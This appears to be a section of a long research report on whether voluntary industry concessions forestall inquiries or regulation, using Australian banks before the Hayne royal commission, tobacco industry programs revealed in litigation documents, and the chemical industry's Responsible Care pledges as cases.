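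The hearings brought out other facts. In April 2018 a witness confirmed that Count Financial, a Commonwealth Bank business, had kept charging fees to clients who had died. This public questioning led other firms to check, apparently for the first time, whether they had done the same, though no rule had stopped them from checking earlier. National Australia Bank reported a breach in May. In June, AMP reported that it had kept or failed to properly refund insurance premiums charged to 3,124 members after their deaths, and by September it had raised the number of affected customers to 4,645.

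Hayne also changed how people understood the conduct. ASIC and the firms had treated it as careless record keeping that called for a refund. Hayne pointed out that some firms took the money even though their own records showed that the customer had no adviser or had died. He thought a jury could find this dishonest, which would make it a crime. ASIC appears not to have considered criminal law until a witness was asked about it in August 2018. That month it began examining one firm, and in November Hayne referred information about at least two more. A referral is not a finding of guilt, and he did not name the firms.

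The table sets the banks' main offers, and some subjects that their program left out, beside Hayne's conclusions.

| Subject | What the banks had offered | What Hayne found or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses for branch staff | To carry out Sedgwick's 21 recommendations by 2020 | Carry them out in full |
| Code of practice | A stronger code, still voluntary | Make breaking the code's key promises a breach of the law |
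| Employees with a record of misconduct | A register, later replaced by reference checks | Reference checks and a new disciplinary system for financial advisers |
| Customers whose adviser cannot pay compensation | To "evaluate" a compensation scheme of last resort | Set one up |
| Cash-machine fees | Abolition | No recommendation |
| Fees for no service | Nothing specific, beyond refunds already under way | A$850 million or more in compensation, possible crimes, and yearly renewal of fee arrangements |
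| Older commissions still being paid to financial advisers | Nothing | End them |
| Unsolicited selling of insurance and pension products | Nothing | Prohibit it |

In the top half of the table, the banks had identified real problems, and Hayne mostly wanted to make their solutions complete or binding. On the code, for example, he wrote that customers had to be able to enforce the promises if codes were to be "more than public relations puffs." In the bottom rows, however, most of the serious misconduct was in financial advice, pensions and insurance, while the banks had concentrated on branches, accounts and complaints. A customer advocate is also little help to customers who have died or who do not know that they are paying for nothing.

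The banks may not have chosen their reforms to draw attention away from the worst conduct. Hayne's account suggests that several of them had not investigated it thoroughly enough to know its extent. But those banks could not offer to fix problems they had not found, so the result for customers was much the same either way.

### The case for the banks

The banks' association acknowledged failures in financial advice, credit, insurance and the treatment of customers in hardship in its submission to the commission. Individual banks went further than the joint program. Westpac (2018) listed more than 150 changes, including lowering transaction fees for 1.3 million customers and cutting the number of consumer products it sold by more than half.

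The pay reforms are their strongest evidence. Hayne endorsed Sedgwick's work, telling the banks in Recommendation 5.5 to implement it fully. Sedgwick reviewed the banks' progress in 2021. The Australian Banking Association's *Final Sedgwick Review confirms banks putting customers first in pay systems* (2021) reported that he had found links between pay and sales to be rare and indirect, and that bonuses that accelerated with sales had gone. In a survey, retail staff typically described their bank as more focused on customers than on sales.

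The review calls for caution because the association commissioned and publicized it, and because Sedgwick was assessing how well banks had followed his own advice. The banks also did much of the work during or after the royal commission, so nobody can say how much they would have finished without it. Still, they had accepted the recommendations and the 2020 deadline before the commission existed, and bank employees could easily have contradicted Sedgwick's specific findings about bonuses if they were wrong.

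It is less clear whether the change has lasted. AFIA's *Review of Australia's four major banks 2023-2024* reports that in 2025 the parliamentary committee asked banks that had recently raised the caps on lenders' bonuses to reconsider. According to The Adviser's *Majors urged to 'reconsider' their 'troubling' banker bonuses*, the banks were using high sales bonuses to stop their lenders from leaving to become mortgage brokers. The higher caps do not undo the whole reform, since most branch staff do not arrange home loans, but they show that the old incentive can return once competitors offer it.

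Hayne's other recommendations depended less on the banks' goodwill. Five years later, the consumer group CHOICE listed gains including a legal duty for mortgage brokers to act in their clients' best interests, the extension of unfair-contract law to insurance, and a law that holds senior executives accountable. These changes did not end misconduct. In March 2026, the *Chair's foreword* from the House Standing Committee on Economics criticized the Commonwealth Bank over about A$280 million it had charged low-income customers.

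### Who bought the delay?

About 19 months passed between the banks' program and the announcement of the commission. The simplest explanation for most of that delay is that the government did not want a commission and had the votes to prevent one.

Morrison refused on April 8, 2016, before the banks had announced anything, so their program cannot have caused the original refusal. The next turning point was the election that July, which Labor lost. SBS News' *Former Hawke adviser leads banking review* described the pay review as part of the industry's response to the threat of a commission, but said the coalition's victory made the threat recede. The timing of the government's reversal also suggests that its hold on parliament mattered more than the reforms. In November 2017 the banks had more reforms to show than ever, yet the government gave in within days of losing control of the House.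 Asked what had changed, Turnbull mentioned that "our numbers are down." In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Leigh Sales, ABC 7.30* (2017), Morrison described the absence of two members as "just the straight maths."

Nor did the reforms reduce public demand. Essential Report's *Would you support or oppose holding a Royal Commission into the banking* shows the same question over time:

| Poll | Support | Oppose |
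|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 59% | 15% |
| August 2016 | 64% | 13% |
| February 2017 | 64% | 16% |
| November 2017 | 64% | 12% |

In the bankers' association's own poll from October 2016, just over a third of people supported a commission. But that poll described the limits of a commission's powers, and about 40 percent of respondents neither supported nor opposed one. The association got the "sharp drop" in its headline by comparing this result with another company's poll, which had asked a different question.

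People noticed the reforms. The industry's tracking research, summarized by Regulation Tomorrow, found in November 2017 that views of the banks had improved significantly. People still wanted an inquiry despite this improvement, which fits what Kim and colleagues found for Coca-Cola.

The concessions could still have mattered inside parliament, where the government's margin was sometimes a single vote. Backbenchers were hearing from constituents who felt mistreated by banks, and members who wanted to stay loyal needed an answer to give them. The reforms may have made it easier for Christensen to back down over the earlier bill. There is no direct evidence that they did, and party loyalty is powerful on its own. In April 2016, 58 percent of coalition voters supported a commission when pollsters asked a plain question, but only 41 percent did when the question mentioned that Turnbull opposed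 it.

Ministers did use reform as a reason to refuse a commission, but they relied mainly on the government's own measures, such as a new complaints authority and stricter accountability for executives. Turnbull argued that a commission would have stalled these, because everyone would have waited for its findings. Labor's *Banking Royal Commission* (2017) replied that an earlier commission would already have finished, and that Turnbull had let "rorts and rip-offs" continue for more than 18 months. When the government announced the inquiry in November 2017, in Turnbull's *Royal Commission* (2017), ministers undertook that it would not "defer, delay or limit" any reform already in progress. This weakened the government's argument, since ministers could probably have made the same promise in April 2016.

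## What do the tobacco industry's own documents show?

The Australian banks' motives must partly be inferred. The tobacco companies' motives are easier to establish, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to hand over their internal files. Legal settlements, including the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between the largest US cigarette companies and most of the states, then required them to make the files public. *The “We Card” Program* (Apollonio and Malone, 2010) reported that more than 50 million were available online. Researchers can therefore compare what the companies told the public with what their executives, lobbyists and lawyers told one another.

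### The "Frank Statement" and the research committee

In 1953, two studies linking smoking to lung cancer alarmed smokers and cigarette executives. On December 15, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the help of Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. PBS's *A Council of War* reproduces part of a Hill & Knowlton memo, written nine days after the meeting, that refers to "a serious problem of public relations."

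The idea for the committee came from the firm's head, John Hill. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who writes that Hill thought the industry's best public relations approach was to become a major sponsor of medical research. Sponsoring research would imply that the existing studies were inadequate and make the companies look like participants in science rather than critics of it.

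On January 4, 1954, the companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health," to put a scientist with a national reputation in charge, and to appoint an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the tobacco industry.

The immediate danger was that smokers would believe the studies and quit. The companies were not trying to head off a particular inquiry or rule, so the episode only partly fits the definition of a case used here. But the committee could serve as a substitute for an inquiry, since the companies could answer questions about cancer by pointing to research still under way. They also chose its remit and funded it.

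The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted 45 years. The companies' best defense is that they kept their promise, as they argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), filed in a federal racketeering lawsuit. By their count, the council spent more than $300 million on 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. Some of these reported links between smoking and disease, and the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health official, cited council-funded work many times. Brandt, who testified for the government, agreed under cross-examination that the companies had decided in December 1953 to do "good science, independent science."

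Some details in the same brief are less helpful to the companies. From 1966 to 1990 the council also ran "special projects," which the companies funded for use in lawsuits and regulatory disputes. The scientific board had no role in approving them. The companies said they kept this money separate from the main grants, but their lawyers took an interest in those grants too. In 1978 the council's legal counsel advised against funding a study of how nicotine affects the central nervous system. Sheldon Sommers, a member of the scientific board, protested that the organization should be renamed the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research." The council funded the study two months later. The companies presented this as proof of the board's independence, and Sommers does seem to have been independent. But his protest also shows that lawyers were vetting a scientific proposal.

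In 1979 Thomas Osdene, a scientist at Philip Morris, complained in a memo that a council program exposing animals to smoke was "misdirected since its main mission seems to be to prove that smoking causes cancer." The following year, the board declined to fund a third long study. The companies replied that nobody had shown that the board saw Osdene's memo, and that the first study had failed to produce lung cancer in the animals. The contractor's project director agreed that it was reasonable to expect the third study to fail as well. The memo may not have influenced the decision, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to investigate every aspect of smoking and health.

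### What Judge Kessler found

The government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which was written for organized crime but also allows civil suits. In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all, of the areas alleged." She found that in the 1950s they had begun a joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease that they acknowledged in internal documents. She treated the research council as part of the enterprise through which they acted, and in one heading of her opinion she described "joint research activity directed by defendants' executives and lawyers."

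The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported Kessler's conclusion that the companies had also suppressed research and destroyed documents. She found the smallest defendant, Liggett, not liable. An appeals court upheld her findings in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, these ran in 2017 and 2018, more than six decades after the Frank Statement, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

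Kessler's ruling is compatible with the companies' grant figures, because most of the 1,200 scientists could have done honest work while the companies used the existence of that work to mislead people. By promising to fund research, the companies implied that nobody yet knew whether cigarettes were dangerous. That was arguable in 1954, when scientists had not reached a consensus, but the companies kept saying it as it became steadily harder to defend. An observer who checked only whether the money was spent and the board was qualified would have concluded that the industry was keeping its word.

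### The advertising code of 1964

The government eventually held its own inquiry. In January 1964 the Surgeon General published an expert committee's report, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the Federal Trade Commission proposed requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements.

The companies announced an advertising code that April. They agreed not to aim advertisements at people under 21 and not to make health claims without the approval of an outside administrator, a former governor of New Jersey, who could fine them up to $100,000. They were clearly trying to head off a rule, since the inquiry had already reported.

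The commission issued its rule in June anyway, but in 1965 Congress replaced it with a milder law. The law required a warning on packs but barred the commission from requiring one in advertisements for several years. The companies therefore got much of what they wanted, although it is unclear how much the code contributed. Legislators from tobacco-growing states had their own reasons to weaken the rule and would probably have tried even without the code. The reprieve was also temporary, because Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971.

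Later evidence from Britain suggests why the industry valued codes like this one. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a review of the evidence from tobacco, cites a 1989 planning document from a major UK-based company. The document showed that companies knew voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work, but promoted them to prevent mandatory rules and gain access to governments. This is only indirect evidence about the American code, which other people had written years earlier.

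Cigarette companies also evaded legal restrictions. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), their spending on marketing, adjusted for inflation, fell by nearly a quarter when the broadcast ban took effect. By 1975 it was higher than before the ban, because the companies had moved the money into other kinds of promotion. A fair test of a voluntary code would compare it with what a law would have achieved, which may be less than the law's supporters hoped.

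### Youth-smoking programs in the 1990s

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In August 1995 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule to restrict the sale and marketing of cigarettes to minors. That year the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organization, created We Card, which gave shops signs and training to help them check customers' ages. We Card replaced an earlier program called "Ask First—It's the Law."

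The We Card program came too late to prevent the hearings. Any threat of further hearings by the same subcommittee receded after the November 1994 elections, when the Democrats lost the House and the subcommittee's chairman lost his post. As in Australia, an election probably helped the industry more than any concession did. The industry used its youth programs mainly to head off new rules, along with the enforcement of existing ones.

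Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz set out the evidence on motive in 2002. They analyzed nearly 500 industry documents released through the litigation of the 1990s, covering programs that went back to the previous decade. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) summarizes what they found:

- In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programs' value as a legislative tool.
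- The programs often presented smoking as an adult choice, a theme that the institute hoped "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry." The researchers found no sign that the programs ever discussed addiction or other dangers of smoking.
- In 1991 Philip Morris staff wrote that they would judge their youth initiatives by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer laws "restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities," and by whether favorable laws passed.
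- The companies studied the programs' effects on public relations and legislation in detail, but the researchers found no industry study of whether they reduced smoking.

The 1991 document is especially revealing because it defines the program's success. A company that mainly wanted fewer teenagers to smoke would at some point have measured success by counting teenage smokers. A lobbyist's mention of the program's political value is weaker evidence, since it might only reflect the lobbyist's job.

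For their later study of the We Card program, Apollonio and Malone screened more than 30,000 documents and drew on about 200, dated from 1995 to 2006. They concluded that the industry intended We Card to improve the industry's image and to reduce both regulation and law enforcement. The program's organizers presented it as the work of a coalition of businesses, but the coalition's director admitted privately that the Tobacco Institute provided most of the money, which was "not something that I advertise." In a 1999 plan, the coalition noted that retailers' associations were citing We Card training as "evidence that further restrictions and taxes aren't necessary."

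The youth programs came closest to heading off an investigation in the case of undercover checks on shops. Police and health officials sometimes sent minors to buy cigarettes, to test whether shops would sell to them. A confidential 1996 report for the coalition suggested that retailers could use We Card to discourage these stings. It described a convenience store executive who presented the program to city councils and state legislators whenever possible. He knew of no stings on his stores and thought these contacts were the reason. He could have been wrong or lucky, but the report recommended the approach to others.

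### Did the programs reduce smoking?

The evidence that We Card worked is weak. Its organizers said that five states had reported success, but they supported this with two testimonials, a survey of what retailers knew, a study with no stated sample size and a comparison of violations in two years. A North Carolina newspaper reported in 1996 that more than a quarter of retail workers failed to check minors' identification even after receiving the program's materials. Others checked it, saw that the customer was too young and sold the cigarettes anyway. In 2003 Philip Morris staff cited research suggesting that young people got only 19 percent of their cigarettes from shops, so even perfect compliance might have done little.

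We Card also competed with a government program. California required shops to post a sign with a phone number for reporting sales to minors. Apollonio and Malone report that in 2008 half of the state's retailers complied, while three-quarters displayed We Card signs. In 2003 the state's attorney general had threatened to sue because the coalition's materials seemed likely to lead retailers to break state law, and the coalition changed them.

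Teenage tobacco use rose through most of the 1990s and then began to fall, according to Lantz's *Youth Smoking Prevention Policy*. Both trends are weak evidence about the industry's programs, because prices, advertising and public campaigns were changing too. A 2006 study by Melanie Wakefield and colleagues provides better evidence. It compared teenagers' exposure to the companies' televised prevention advertisements with their answers to national surveys. Advertisements aimed at teenagers had no clear benefit. Older students with greater exposure to advertisements aimed at parents were more likely to smoke, but the study was not a randomized experiment, so it cannot prove that the advertisements were the cause. A later Surgeon General's report, quoted by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, concluded more narrowly that the companies' programs "have not demonstrated an impact"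 on youth smoking.

The programs did not stop the FDA from issuing its rule in 1996 either. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2000 because Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in 2009, and the FDA reissued the rule in 2010. The companies gained most of that delay through litigation rather than through We Card.

### The international marketing standards of 2001

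In October 2000, governments began negotiating a tobacco treaty under the World Health Organization (WHO). In September 2001, Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco published international marketing standards, in which they agreed to limit where they advertised and promised not to target young people. The companies had considered having an independent body audit compliance, but did not include one in the published standards.

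The companies were again trying to head off a rule, in this case the treaty. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, an analysis of company documents about the treaty, found that the companies worked together on a global voluntary code as an alternative. They also hoped that voluntary measures and charitable projects would make them seem credible enough to be included in the treaty discussions.

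Industry documents show that in Lebanon in 2000, after health officials discussed a ban on tobacco advertising, industry representatives planned to approach the ministry informally with youth-smoking programs. They also proposed to list marketing practices that they "may be willing to concede, preferably voluntarily," or under threat of a new law if necessary. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes their hope that this would "put the matter to bed" for years. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms look for the smallest concession that will keep their critics quiet, and the Lebanese plan comes close to that calculation.

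In India, the industry promoted its own advertising code before the health ministry introduced legislation in December 1994. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* reports that the industry's Indian lobby group said it wanted to work with the country's advertising standards council. The group then rejected the council's proposal, which would have banned celebrity testimonials and pictures of models holding cigarettes, evidently because the industry wanted self-regulation only on its own terms.

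The global effort failed in its main aim. On May 21, 2003, the WHO's governing body unanimously adopted the treaty, which gained 168 signatories, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. The treaty commits its members to a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, as far as their constitutions allow.

### How far can the case be trusted?

Lawyers suing a company ask for documents that will help them win, and researchers then search those documents for terms that interest them. A few hundred documents chosen this way from tens of millions could misrepresent what most employees thought. Many of the researchers also had strong views. Landman worked for the American Lung Association of Colorado, and Glantz publicly urged schools and health departments not to be deceived by the programs.

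The archive is also incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* notes that companies have withheld some important documents under claims of legal privilege and confidentiality. It warns that written records alone cannot prove that a company's efforts caused a particular result. The Kessler case helps guard against selective quotation, because the companies could put each document in context and call their own witnesses. They persuaded the judge on some points but lost on most.

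Some employees were probably sincere. Sommers risked his position over a grant, and some people working on youth programs must have wanted fewer children to smoke. Memos can also make employees look more cynical than they were, since a manager who needs a budget for a worthwhile program may justify it by its benefits to the company. By 2005 the companies said they had changed. Philip Morris had stopped advertising in magazines, supported FDA regulation of cigarettes and tied executives' pay to a new mission statement. Kessler nevertheless found it reasonably likely that the companies would break the law again. Sincere staff can improve a program, but they rarely decide how the company measures the program's success or whether it fights laws that would work better than the program.

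The tobacco case is an uncertain guide to other industries. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so a concession that removed the harm would have removed most of the business. Keeping even the narrower promise to discourage teenage smoking would have reduced future sales, because nearly nine in ten adult smokers in the US had started by the age of 18. A bank, by contrast, can refund wrongly charged fees and stay in business. *The perils of ignoring history* (2009) drew lessons from tobacco for food companies, which sell something people need and can change recipes without closing down. Such companies have less reason to make empty promises, though they may still do so when a real change would be expensive.

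The tobacco companies made three of the four concessions to prevent regulation, and the fourth, the Frank Statement, to calm public fear. The documents are therefore strong evidence that firms sometimes make concessions to prevent regulation, but weak evidence about whether concessions prevent formal inquiries. They also show what a company can keep hidden when nobody compels it to open its files. Most of the documents that explain what came of the 1953 Plaza Hotel meeting became public more than 40 years later, through the courts.

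## Did the chemical industry's pledges change its conduct?

Researchers can read the tobacco companies' reasons for making promises but have had trouble measuring what the promises achieved. The results are easier to measure in the chemical industry because, since 1987, US factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Economists can use these reports to compare plants whose owners made a promise with plants whose owners did not.

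Congress passed the reporting law in 1986 after two accidents. In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Some legislators also wanted an independent board to investigate chemical accidents, as the NTSB does for plane crashes. The industry responded with a set of pledges called Responsible Care.

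### What the companies promised

Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's *Responsible Care* (2004) traces the program to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian chemical producers' association wrote in 1979. Some companies refused to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership and turned the statement into detailed codes over the next few years. It hoped to forestall restrictive regulation, and its president warned that the industry could "suddenly find itself the target of harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions."

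Large companies also had a commercial reason to act together. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometers of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. An accident at one company could therefore hurt safer companies too.

The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the program in 1988. The association wanted to improve the industry's image and expected stricter regulation after the accidents at Bhopal and Institute, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Its members ratified the program in October 1989.

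According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), American members agreed to ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up certain programs and employ certain specialists, but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

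Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote. It offered help to companies that were falling behind. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association was lenient partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can go in punishing one another.

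The Canadian program became stricter. A panel of outsiders, including environmental and labor advocates, reviewed the draft codes. Starting in 1993, members had to publish their emissions, and outside verification began in 1994. The association asked one company to leave for not doing the required work with the public. Between 1992 and 1999, members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent.

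Moffet and colleagues do not attribute the whole reduction to Responsible Care, since the government had also introduced reporting rules, legal limits and voluntary programs of its own. These causes are hard to separate because nearly all Canadian chemical manufacturers belonged to the association, leaving few outsiders for comparison.

### Comparing members with non-members

Most chemical companies in the United States did not join the program. They could serve as a *comparison group*, similar firms whose record helps show what members would have done without the pledge. For the years 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

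King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

The study found that the companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. A company with a poor record has more to gain from a respectable label, and it may also have more to learn from other members.

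The table shows whether members improved faster once the program began. It gives the change in the yearly rate at which emissions fell, from 1987–1989 to 1990–1996, calculated from King and Lenox's estimates. The "adjusted" rows allow for lasting differences between individual firms or plants.

| Analysis | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 11 points faster | 2 points faster |
| Firms, adjusted | 12 points faster | 1 point faster |
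| Plants | 13 points faster | 6 points faster |
| Plants, adjusted | 19 points faster | 11 points faster |

Members gained less than non-members in every row. Whether members sped up much at all varies by row, and King and Lenox emphasized the firm-level result, in which members barely did. In a separate analysis of performance relative to the rest of the industry, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other firms.

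Several things could have made the program look worse than it was. Members may have reported their emissions more completely, which would make them look dirtier, or they may already have made the easiest cuts. Responsible Care might also have helped non-members improve by drawing critics' attention to them.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A Responsible Care member could truthfully advertise a large reduction, and a reader who couldn't compare members with non-members would probably have credited the program.

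### The problem of who joins

Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways that affect pollution. Companies may join because their plants are unusually hard to clean up, which would hide the benefits of a useful program, or because they were about to clean up anyway, which would make a program look effective even if it did nothing.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with this by using the fact that companies join Responsible Care, not individual plants. Their earlier draft uses Dow as an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Economists call the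 New Jersey pressure an *instrumental variable*. It affects whether the Louisiana plant is a member without directly changing that plant's pollution, so it helps isolate the effect of membership.

They applied this method, and a second based on which firms had belonged to the association before the program existed, to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year on average, so the difference equals about four years of that decline. Members' pollution may still have fallen over time, but the estimate implies that it was higher than it would have been if they had stayed out.

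The size of this effect is uncertain. In the researchers' earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, most analyses found no effect on pollution per employee, and several found an increase of 7 to 9 percent. Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants, compared with 2.6 percent at other plants. The members' advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for factors such as a plant's earlier pollution, size and line of business.

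The method also depends on an assumption that could be wrong. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would look worse for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. The researchers tested their assumptions statistically, but such tests cannot rule out every problem of this kind. Still, the two teams used different methods, and neither found that membership reduced pollution.

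King and Lenox suggest that a member might pollute more because membership can act as a "smoke screen." When clean and dirty companies carry the same label, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones to pressure, so a dirty company can relax its efforts. This is a form of the free-rider problem, and the lack of penalties made it worse.

### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The program looks much better on accidents, the reason it was created. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

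The gap between the two estimates makes the size of the benefit hard to judge, and so does the estimate for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes. That estimate was a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction for accidents of all kinds. Accidents of one kind should not normally fall by more than the total, so either the estimates are imprecise or they rest on different counts. Both methods nevertheless indicated fewer accidents at members' plants.

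Companies' incentives may explain why accidents fell and pollution did not. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, kills its workers and attracts news coverage. Routine emissions harm mostly other people, few of whom can trace the harm to a particular plant. Companies are more likely to keep a promise that nobody enforces when keeping it also benefits them.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the others, and found that this damage grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the program began. The companies had wanted this protection, and may have partly deserved it if members were having fewer serious accidents. But they got it while their pollution record was no better than that of non-members.

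### What outside certification added

By the early 2000s, the association was changing the program. The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, reported the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped the program improve.

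The biggest change was mandatory certification by outside auditors. The association launched it in 2005 and required every member to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. This addressed the most common criticism of the original program, that companies graded themselves.

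Two studies found no statistically significant effect from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with emissions from other plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification could still have had a small benefit that these methods could not detect.

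The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not require emissions to fall to any particular level. A company with modest goals and good paperwork could therefore pass.

Regulation had also expanded. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Non-members therefore had to do much of what members had promised, so certification could add less. This growth suggests that Responsible Care did not prevent regulation in the United States, though it may have softened or delayed some of the rules.

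### The Chemical Safety Board

Responsible Care also did not prevent Congress from creating an investigative body. The same month the association's members ratified the program, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. A year later, in amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board, and modeled it on the NTSB.

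The law requires the board to investigate accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents and inspect the site. It publishes its findings on the cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine companies or write rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department, which includes the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), must respond to its recommendations but need not accept them. As with the NTSB, people suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence.

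The board did not open until 1998, mainly because it had no money. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed to leave it unfunded and have the EPA and OSHA investigate major accidents instead. Congress funded it in the 1998 budget. The chemical industry's promises may have made the delay easier to defend, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the administration's wish to save money and avoid duplication is enough to explain the delay.

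A 2026 disaster shows what such a board can learn. On May 26, a tank of caustic liquid failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reports that a company official defended the mill's safety record, while some victims' relatives questioned its safety culture. Three months after the failure, the board reported that an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed (OPB, *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*, 2026). The board was still investigating the cause.

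The Chemical Safety Board lacks authority over companies and regulators, so known dangers can remain in place. In November 2026 the board repeated a warning about remote isolation equipment, which lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance. The Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019 and reported that the board's recommendations to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years.

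The board is also small, with a budget of $14 million and fewer than 50 employees. President Trump has repeatedly proposed closing it, including in his budgets for 2026 and 2027. His administration told Sherwood that the board's independence from the president was unconstitutional and that its work duplicated that of the EPA and OSHA, much as the Clinton administration argued three decades earlier. The board's staff replied that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. Regulators do look into accidents, but they may have trouble judging whether their own rules or inspections were at fault.

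Congress has kept the board open so far. In January 2026 it approved the full $14 million, as Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported. For 2027, the House and Senate each passed temporary bills over the summer that would continue funding at 2026 levels into December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). But only two of the board's five seats are filled, too few for a quorum, and both members' terms end in February 2027.

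The American Chemistry Council opposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, according to the Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025). The industry had once hoped to forestall regulation, but its trade association was now defending a body that investigates its members. The association may value the board's work because companies can learn from each other's accidents. It may also prefer the board, which cannot impose penalties, to an investigator that can.

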